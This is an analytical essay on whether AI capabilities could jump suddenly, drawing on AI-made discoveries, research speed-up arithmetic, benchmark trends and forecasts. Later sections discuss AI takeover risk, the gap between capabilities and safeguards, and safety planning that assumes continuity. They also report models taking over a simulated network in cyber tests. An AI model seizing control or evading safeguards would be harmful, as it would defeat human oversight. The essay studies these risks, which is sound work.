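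These cases are all successes, and we hear much less about the problems that AI systems tried and failed to solve. In late November Aaronson was still waiting for a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in his field. Even so, there are too many successes to dismiss as luck. OpenAI released 372 results in one day in October. Premise 4 was true in mathematics. A searcher with enough patience and knowledge could find many prized results that gifted people had spent decades looking for.

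### The disputed enzyme

The evidence from biology is thinner. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that copies of Claude, working semi-independently, searched DNA data for families of proteins that nobody had characterised. They found enzymes next to repeated stretches of DNA. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

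The DNA came from viruses that infect bacteria, and about 950 agents took part, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). The search lasted 21 hours:

*950 × 21 ≈ 20,000 hours*

That is about ten years of work for one person. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a biologist's, but the calculation shows how a search can finish quickly and still take a lot of work.

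A team at the University of Copenhagen says it had already been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had also shared its work with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the university, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" in CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and its biologists can't read them.

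If Anthropic is right, its agents found in a day something that a human team had been working on for years. But people may have pointed the agents towards the right place, as Mestre claims. Either way, people had already reached these enzymes, so the find is evidence that AI can search quickly, but not that it can find things people can't.

A biologist can confirm from the DNA data that the genes and the repeats are there. Finding out what they do takes experiments, which human scientists carry out in Anthropic's laboratory. The company didn't yet know their function when it announced the find. Researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and took 25 years to turn the system into a gene editor.

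### Why cheap checking matters

More trials are useful only if somebody can tell which ones succeeded. In mathematics a computer can often do this at once. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran the Lean proof through three independent checking programs, and all three accepted it. Passing these checks doesn't show that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about, so the audit also unpacked the definitions and confirmed that they matched the original problem.

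Checking is slower when people have to do it. In August Alpöge released a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling it "so poorly written". After OpenAI's release in October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood hardly any of the proofs. Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, compared the AI's solution to something written on psychedelics. Aaronson could still be fairly sure the solution was correct because it had a Lean certificate.

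Programs are also cheap to test, since developers can run them and measure the results. Drugs, materials and machines need experiments, and faster thinking doesn't make cells grow or metal fatigue any sooner. If researchers do their thinking and their experiments one after the other, the gain is:

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time on experiments + share on thinking ÷ speed-up in thinking)*

Suppose AI makes the thinking a thousand times faster but experiments take as long as before. A field that spends half its time on experiments would then advance about twice as fast, one that spends a tenth would advance about ten times as fast, and one that spends a thousandth would advance about 500 times as fast.

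Designing a protein binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, has historically taken months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving two models 48 hours and up to 12,500 chip-hours, or about 260 chips running for two days, to design binders for several targets at once. If faster design saves four months on a drug that then takes ten years to develop and test, the drug arrives only about 3% sooner.

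Claude used existing software to predict which binders would work, so part of the testing didn't need a laboratory. But when there are many candidates and few of them work, an imperfect test can pass far more bad designs than good ones. If 1,000 out of a billion designs work, and a program passes every good design and 1% of the bad ones, about 10 million designs pass. A laboratory would have to test 10,000 of those on average to find one that works. Mathematicians don't have this problem, because a proof checker almost never passes a bad proof.

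### A century of progress in a decade?

William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could soon drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They start from the total amount of research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that AI's contribution is growing far more quickly:

- Developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power for their largest training runs each year, and better algorithms make each unit of it go 3 times as far. Together, these amount to a more than tenfold increase.
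- The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Companies can therefore run about 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year.
- AI research effort will at some point equal all human research effort. If the trends last until then, the total will go on growing at least 25-fold a year.

The estimate leaves out better ways of using trained models, which might raise the figure from 25 to 75. It also leaves out the advantage of having smarter researchers, not just more of them.

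MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect these trends to last forever. They think training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before hitting limits such as electricity supply, and that algorithms might improve 1,000-fold in the same period. Together, these would multiply to a ten-million-fold gain, or about fivefold a year for a decade, which is at most half the current pace.

A rough calculation shows why even that would be a great deal. If human research effort grows by 4% a year, the next century will contain about 1,240 times as much research as this year. AI research that starts level with human research and grows fivefold a year would exceed that total in its sixth year:

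*1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906*

If AI research only doubled every year, it would reach 1,023 in a decade, which is not far short. The conclusion therefore depends little on the exact growth rate and much more on whether AI research can replace human research, including laboratory work.

The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical of much stronger claims about runaway AI progress, but some of his objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) apply here too. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, citing Bloom and colleagues' figures on Moore's law, and that enormous growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in what computers can do, as in chess.

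Diminishing returns as steep as those in chip research would not stop the speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Sustaining Moore's law took an 18-fold rise in research effort over more than four decades, but effort that grows fivefold a year rises that much in less than two years. Diminishing returns are a stronger objection to the idea that AI progress could keep accelerating for long, because the growth in chips and electricity will eventually slow while the remaining ideas keep getting harder to find.

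Thorstad's other main objection is that if progress needs several things at once, the slowest becomes a bottleneck. I find this more serious, because the arithmetic about experiments applies however many AI researchers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and particle physics and drug development less. They wrote this in March 2025, and the discoveries of 2026 fit it well.

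### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and medicine in how quickly ideas can be tested. A new training method is a program, so researchers can try it on a small model within hours. But testing it at full scale can take months and a large share of a company's chips, and some methods look bad until someone tries them at that scale.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year.

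Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast progress, but it doesn't mean that research goes twice as fast. Suppose a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks and failed attempts cost nothing. Delegating 46% of the work would then multiply output by at most:

*1 ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.9*

At 23%, the same calculation gives a gain of 1.3. The real gain is probably smaller, because researchers also have to check the results and wait for experiments. Longer projects are harder to automate. An agent that had to complete five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, would finish all five about 2% of the time.

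Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

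He may have been talking up his company's products, or the latest models may have helped more than earlier ones. The two statements could also both be true. If AI research gets harder every year, as research on chips did, a laboratory might need a lot of help from AI just to keep its old pace. Similarly, chip designers have used computers to design better ones for decades, and Moore's law stayed smooth.

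### Where faster search could bring jumps

Faster search repairs part of the unexplored-space argument. The number of competent trials may rise a hundredfold or more within a few years, which is a specific reason to accept premise 4 that most earlier fields lacked. The size of the space still adds little support to the argument.

The case for sudden jumps is good in mathematics, where large jumps over calendar time have already happened, and in algorithms and other software that people can test quickly. Even there, the gain in performance will be small if existing methods are close to the limit, as they were for spanning trees.

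The argument is weaker for new ways of training AI. Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments a week, and AI raises the number of promising ideas from 2,000 to 2 million. The laboratory can still run only 1,000 experiments a week, so it benefits only if AI is good at choosing which ideas to test or at making the tests smaller. A jump could come from an idea whose value is clear from a small experiment, as Byrnes expects of a brain-like method. If every important idea needs a huge training run, progress will depend on the supply of chips.

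For drugs, materials and machines, faster search mostly means more candidates waiting to be tested in the laboratory. That could change if simulations became accurate enough to replace most experiments. This has partly happened with proteins. Biologists once spent months or years working out the shape of a single protein, and can now often predict it in minutes. But researchers would have to compare a new simulation with many real experiments before they could trust it, which would give other people some warning.

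## Have AI capabilities jumped so far?

If AI itself had leapt ahead, new models' test scores should show it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a broad record of those scores. It combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023. In October 2026 two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, shared the record of 169, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. On 11 November the newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain was worth:

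*(174 − 169) ÷ 14 ≈ 0.36 years, or about four months*

GPT-6 Astra had come out roughly two months earlier. Subtracting those two months leaves a discontinuity of about two months, far short of the ten years AI Impacts calls moderate.

Fable 5.2 was still better than expected. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026. For mid-November, the line predicted a score of 168, with a 90% chance of a score between 164.5 and 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend. Rescoring may explain some of this, since Epoch AI later raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 169 from the 166 reported in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

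A company's scores can jump without raising the overall record much. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, and its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 about a month later. Those nine points equal nearly eight months of progress, but they only brought Google level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison also exaggerates Google's gain, because Flash models are its smaller ones.

### Much faster gains on narrower tests

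FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Epoch AI revised the problems in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives some of the scores between those dates.

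| Model | Date | Capabilities Index | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | Below 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 159 | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 97.6% |

The index rose steadily while the Tier 4 score shot up and then levelled off, which is normal for a single test. Suppose each extra point on the index multiplies a model's odds of solving a problem by 1.5, which roughly fits these results. A model that solves 7% of the problems at 150 points would then solve 74% at 159, 91% at 162 and 99% at 169. The agreement is partly built in, because Epoch AI calculates the index from benchmarks like this one and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve. But it shows that scores on one test can rise sharply within months without anything unusual happening to the models.

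The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the 21% reported for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

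The size of that jump depends on which curve the score was following, and two earlier data points are too few to tell. If the score was rising in a straight line, from 2.5% to 21% over eleven months, the next 20 points equal about a year of progress, or ten months after subtracting the two since GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success rose about tenfold over those eleven months, and then another 2.6-fold. If the odds normally grow exponentially, the jump equals less than three months of progress after the same subtraction, much like the jump on the Capabilities Index.

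Many users would hardly have noticed the change from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz finds Fable 5.2 no better for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

The most abrupt change was in computer security. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, had never taken it over. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models some extra access.

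Other security tests show a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but nothing like a jump from always failing to always succeeding. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the top difficulty level. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so either the results are noisy or people and AI find different things hard. On a version of the Capabilities Index for security, the best score rose from 165 in April to 171 in October, about the usual pace.

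### How steady progress becomes sudden success

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 67%:

*0.80²⁰ ≈ 0.01 and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67*

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | Practically 0% |
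| 90% | 59% | 12% | Practically 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

A model whose scores on the individual steps of a job rise from respectable to excellent can go from useless to useful for a customer who needs the whole job done.

On one of AISI's smaller simulated networks, which has 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, according to AISI, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three of its ten attempts. If every step were equally hard, these averages would mean that Opus succeeded at about 95.3% of the steps it tried and Mythos at 97.6%. At those rates, Opus should have finished 22% of its attempts and Mythos 46%. Both finished less often, as we would expect if the later steps are harder, but ten attempts are too few to be sure.

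Even on tasks with many steps, progress takes time. If a model's error rate on each step starts at 20% and halves every six months, its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78% over two years. A 100-step task becomes feasible later, but its success rate takes about as long to rise.

This makes the result on AISI's hardest network difficult to explain by a chain of steps alone. To go from finishing fewer than 10% of attempts to finishing more than 90%, a model must make about 22 times fewer errors. But on Irregular's hard challenges, the failure rate fell only from 83% to 61% with GPT-6 Astra. Perhaps one step on the network required something GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do at all, so it always got stuck there. The two models may also differ in size. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at four times the price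 of GPT-6.2 Sol, so Astra models seem to be a more expensive class.

The difficulty of a test also affects when the change appears. Mantell and Stewart describe how, in six months, models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* at its basic difficulty to winning over 90% of games. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra wins 17% of games and the best model wins 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

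### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden improvements before models could do such long tasks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but a version with 13 billion parameters began to get the sums right. They collected dozens of similar cases and pointed out that nobody could have predicted these abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

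Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came mostly from how answers were scored. If an answer has to match exactly, a five-digit answer with four correct digits gets no credit. A model that gets each digit right half the time would score 3% on such answers, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time would score 59%. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size.

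"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that, in a large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. It also showed that harsh enough scoring can make image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly.

Shah and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with the inputs, but they concede that the pass-or-fail measure is often the one that matters. For example, a bank transfer for the wrong amount is a failure even if most of the digits are right. Schaeffer and his co-authors explain well why abilities can seem to appear suddenly, but their explanation doesn't make the consequences more gradual.

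### Predicting when a model will succeed

If partial credit rises smoothly, forecasters may be able to use it to predict complete success. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with up to a thousand times less computing power to predict how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. It also admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict.

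AISI instead bases its forecasts on how long tasks take human experts. Its researchers estimate this time for various security tasks, then find the longest tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 they estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that they had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even that trend predicted.

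For AI to do tasks 16 times as long as its current limit, that limit must double four times, which would take 32 months by the November estimate and 19 by the February one. A forecast like this is much better than nothing, but an organisation that had planned its defences around the November estimate would have had them ready too late.

The simplest improvement is to run each test more times. A model with a 1% chance of success will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time, so a model that fails every attempt in a small test may still succeed occasionally. Counting completed steps also helps, because it shows progress before a model can finish the whole task. Opus 4.6, for example, got halfway through the 32-step network before any model had finished it.

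Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work may be an early sign of another threshold. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models earned 65% of the marks on average, but no model reliably met the standard expected of an employee. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models still didn't meet it.

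If a piece of work has ten requirements and a model meets each of them 65% of the time, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% each, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and a person can often fix the last few mistakes. But an employer who looks only at whether AI can replace a worker might see no progress for years and then a great deal at once.

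### A new method or more inputs?

Bigger training runs and many small improvements can get a model past a threshold on one test without a discovery in an unexplored region. The best candidate for such a discovery is training models to reason at length before they answer, which OpenAI introduced with its first reasoning models in September 2024.

Epoch AI finds that the record on its index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 a year afterwards. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, when the old trend predicted about 134.3. With the old rate at 6.4 points a year, to one more decimal place, o1 was ahead by:

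*(142.7 − 134.3) ÷ 6.4 ≈ 1.3 years*

DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison, because it built its reasoning model, R1, from the same base model as its ordinary model, V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about a year.

DeepSeek said R1's reasoning training cost about $294,000, compared with roughly $6 million for the base model. So this was a jump relative to inputs as well as time, as the unexplored-space argument predicts. But the $294,000 excludes salaries and failed experiments, and R1 needs more computing power for each answer than the base model does.

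It was also a small jump. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better when they write out their reasoning, and they had used trial-and-error training for games for much longer. Combining the two was one step from what already existed, in the sense of premise 4. DeepSeek was only about four months behind OpenAI's first reasoning models.

The increase in the rate of progress has mattered more than the first jump. If the old trend had continued, the best model in November 2026 would have scored about 146. Fable 5.2 scored more than 27 points higher, which put it over four years ahead of that trend. Inputs alone don't explain this well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, with no comparable change in that rate in 2024. But developers did put a far larger share of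 computing power into the new kind of training, and the 27-point gain came over many releases.

AI has had one modest jump that came mainly from a new method, and progress was faster afterward. It has also had several dramatic jumps on particular tests, but more inputs and smaller improvements could explain those. Nothing on the index resembles the leap that most worries Shah and colleagues, a single step from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human work obsolete.

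But a very alarming jump could still fall short of the ten-year standard. At 14 points a year, that standard requires a jump of 140 points, nearly three times the distance from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2.

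## How much should the argument change a forecast?

Sempere judged that 24% of the technologies on his list had made a big jump at some point in their history. To use this figure for AI, a forecaster needs the chance of a jump over a definite period, such as the next three years. Suppose each technology's history lasted 100 years and a jump was equally likely in every one of them. A yearly chance of about 0.27% then fits, because the chance of getting through a century without a jump is:

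*(1 − 0.0027)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.76*

The chance of a jump over three years is about 0.8%. But AI may speed up AI research. If research runs at ten times its former pace, and the chance of a jump depends on the amount of research done rather than the time elapsed, three years would contain thirty years' worth of research and the chance would rise to about 8%.

This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the 100 years is invented and the 24% depends on one person's judgment. The calculation is mainly useful for finding out which assumption matters most.

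| Change to the example | Chance of a big jump in three years |
|---|---|
| None (100-year history, tenfold speed-up) | 8% |
| Typical history of 50 years | 15% |
| Typical history of 300 years | 2.7% |
| No speed-up | 0.8% |
| Twofold speed-up | 1.6% |
| Hundredfold speed-up | 56% |
| Jumps a third as likely because the field is crowded | 2.7% |
| Jumps a fifteenth as likely because the field is crowded | 0.5% |

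The one-fifteenth figure comes from AI Impacts' data, in which product features had about 15 times as many jumps per measure as product performance did.

The speed-up in AI research affects the answer most. Doubling it has the same effect as halving the development time, but we know much less about how fast AI research will be in three years than about how long technologies usually take to develop.

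The 56% is almost certainly too high, because records become rarer as a search goes on. In the random-draw model, the chance of a record depends on how much new research is done relative to all earlier research. If research effort grew by 4% a year over the 100 years, the total doubled about 5.7 times, so the 24% is just under 5% per doubling. All the research so far would equal about 26 years of work at today's pace. Three years at ten times that pace would add another 30 years' worth, slightly more than doubling the total, so the chance of a record would be about 5%. A hundredfold speed-up over the same three years would raise it to about 16%.

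### The middle and the tail

A small chance of a leap can greatly change the extreme outcomes a forecaster should plan for, even though it hardly changes her best guess. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose two forecasters both predict a median gain of 42 points over the next three years. One expects only ordinary progress, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The other adds an 8% chance of a leap of another 100 points, about twice the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2, and lowers her estimate of ordinary progress by a point so that the medians match.

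| Rise over three years | Ordinary progress only | With an 8% chance of a leap |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 29 points | 29 points |
| Median | 42 points | 42 points |
| 90th percentile | 55 points | 61 points |
| 95th percentile | 58 points | 138 points |
| Chance of at least 100 points | Practically 0% | 8% |

The two forecasts can't be told apart by their medians, but they differ in the chance of a large rise. A company that prepares for a rise of 60 points has a 4% chance of being unprepared if progress is ordinary and an 11% chance if a leap is possible. Preparing for 80 points nearly eliminates the risk in the first case but leaves an 8% risk in the second.

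The median should also stay the same because past trends already include the effects of new methods, such as the Transformer and reasoning training. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that new paradigms have let scaling continue when an old approach stopped turning extra resources into results. On this view, if LLMs stop improving, companies will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and then progress will resume. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds extra progress for new methods would count ordinary discoveries twice. Only the possibility of discoveries much larger than the usual ones justifies a fatter tail.

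The possibility of a leap makes early arrival more likely, but ignorance about undiscovered methods can also make late arrival more likely, because if progress needs an idea that nobody has had, it could take decades. The philosopher Toby Ord recommends wide forecasts that allow for both in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026. His own median for AI powerful enough to transform the world was 2038, with an 80% chance that it would take between 3 and 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

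A forecast can have wide tails even without a sudden jump in capability. Genewein and colleagues warn that median forecasts may be uninformative when growth is exponential. They estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. If the true rate is between 5-fold and 20-fold, effective computing power would grow between 125-fold and 8,000-fold in three years.

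### What current forecasts rely on

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

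Their main evidence is a report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold, and they use several methods to work out what comes next:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.
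- Extrapolating researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure, gives a median of February 2027.

All these methods extend trends in automation and research speed. They don't depend on anyone discovering a new way to build AI, so this forecast barely relies on the unexplored-space argument.

The forecast shows how little probability a careful forecaster can give to very large speed-ups. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive distribution had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

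An event with a 4% chance should happen occasionally, but this miss was part of a pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of them were too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. Todd's own forecast was also too slow, even though he had correctly predicted that the existing ways of improving AI would keep working. This is good evidence that forecasters should put more probability on very fast progress, but the surprises so far have mostly come from known methods improving AI faster than expected.

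For a completely new paradigm, Byrnes gives an explicit guess of 5 to 25 years from 2025. If that range covers 80% of his probability, spread evenly, the chance is 4% a year from 2030 to 2050. That is about 15 times the 0.27% in the example above, but it leaves little probability for the next three years.

Shah and colleagues give reasons to expect any rival paradigm to struggle. Companies have bought chips and trained staff for the current approach, and while it keeps working, they have little reason to fund an unproven one. Shah and colleagues know of no alternative that comes close, even at an early stage. They concede that rising training costs increase the reward for finding a cheaper approach.

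Forecasters disagree about research speed and automation far more than any reasonable allowance for a leap would explain. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. A spring 2026 survey of experts and superforecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute found a median forecast of 2050 for AGI, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026).

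Suppose a forecaster adds a separate 5% chance of a leap that would by itself produce AI that outperforms experts. A forecast of 50% would rise to 52.5%, one of 20% to 24%, and one of 1% to about 6%. The unexplored-space argument therefore matters most to people who are confident that progress will be slow. Before adding the 5%, though, even they should check whether their original forecast already includes the possibility of a leap.

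### Danger without a jump

Christiano has argued for years that AI progress will be gradual, yet in November 2026 he warned an audience in Toronto of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

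These views don't require a discontinuity relative to inputs. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that his main worry in the very short term is automated AI research, which could rapidly increase one of those inputs, the quality and quantity of labour that goes into building AI.

Christiano also thinks AI companies' security is too weak. If a company built a very powerful system and delayed using it for safety reasons, someone might steal the system or the methods behind it. He doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong. These problems would be just as serious if AI capabilities always improved smoothly.

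*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that if AI capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them, the gap widens even if neither jumps. Suppose capabilities rise by 14 points a year on some scale and safeguards improve by 10. After five years, the safeguards have fallen a further 20 points behind. Whether that leads to disaster depends on how large the gap was at the start and on what it allows the AI systems to do.

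Someone can think a sudden leap in AI capability is unlikely and still be very worried about the next few years, because gradual progress is reassuring only if it is slow enough for people to respond.

### Safety planning that assumes continuity

In their safety plan for Google DeepMind, which assumes no large jumps relative to inputs, Shah and colleagues can still accept sudden improvements that meet three conditions:

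- They are not too large. A model should not go in one step from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably.
- They are not too frequent. Developers should be able to deal with the occasional surprise at reasonable expense.
- They are not too general. If a model improves suddenly at only one thing, its other weaknesses will probably limit the harm it can do.

If jumps were too large, developers could learn little about the next generation of models from tests on the current one. They would need safeguards ready before seeing any sign of a dangerous ability, and would need to test models at much shorter intervals during training. If jumps were too frequent, companies could not sustain an emergency response to each one, so they would need permanently wider safety margins. If jumps were too general, developers would be wise to isolate every new model and treat it as dangerous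 in all areas until tests showed otherwise.

These measures might not be enough. Shah and colleagues write that if capabilities became completely unpredictable, adequate protection would be economically infeasible. Developers could not prepare for each new model in advance, so they would have to rely on slowing down or stopping.

GPT-6 Astra's sudden success on AISI's hardest network comes close to violating the condition about size. Shah and colleagues searched the research literature and found only a few cases in which a larger model went from chance level to over 90% on a task. In one, GPT-3 suddenly became good at a set of mathematical word problems after training computation increased more than tenfold. But GPT-6 Astra was near the trend on the Capabilities Index, so its success on the network was not part of a general jump.

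A jump could also come from outside the AI companies. If somebody discovers a much better way to use existing models, and it works for ordinary customers, millions of people could suddenly have access to abilities that no safety team has tested. Shah and colleagues call this possibility "potentially destabilizing". Chain-of-thought prompting is a mild example of such a discovery, since it required no retraining. This kind of jump fits the unexplored-space argument unusually well, because trying a new way to use a model takes few resources and many people can do it at once. Testing new models before release would not prevent such a jump, so companies would have to keep monitoring how people use the old ones.

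### Signs that should change the estimate

Several observations would make a jump relative to inputs more likely:

- A new design improves faster than the Transformer across several sizes, or matches LLMs using a small fraction of the data or computing power.
- A model does far better than its developers predicted on many tests at once. This would be informative because broad averages are usually predictable. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, from models trained with a twentieth of the computing power.
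- A leading company moves much of its computing power away from LLMs while they are still improving, a risk that companies have little reason to take without strong results.
- Somebody shows that a widely shared belief about what can't work is wrong, as the discoverers of the ceramic superconductors did.

Other observations would make one less likely:

- Companies greatly increase their inputs and get only ordinary gains.
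- Promising new methods turn out to need enormous training runs, so that other people can see them coming.
- Competitors keep matching each new method within months.
- AI research becomes several times faster, but capabilities rise only in proportion.

Something like the first of these happened in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year. Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Progress on software tasks was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but there were no very large jumps.

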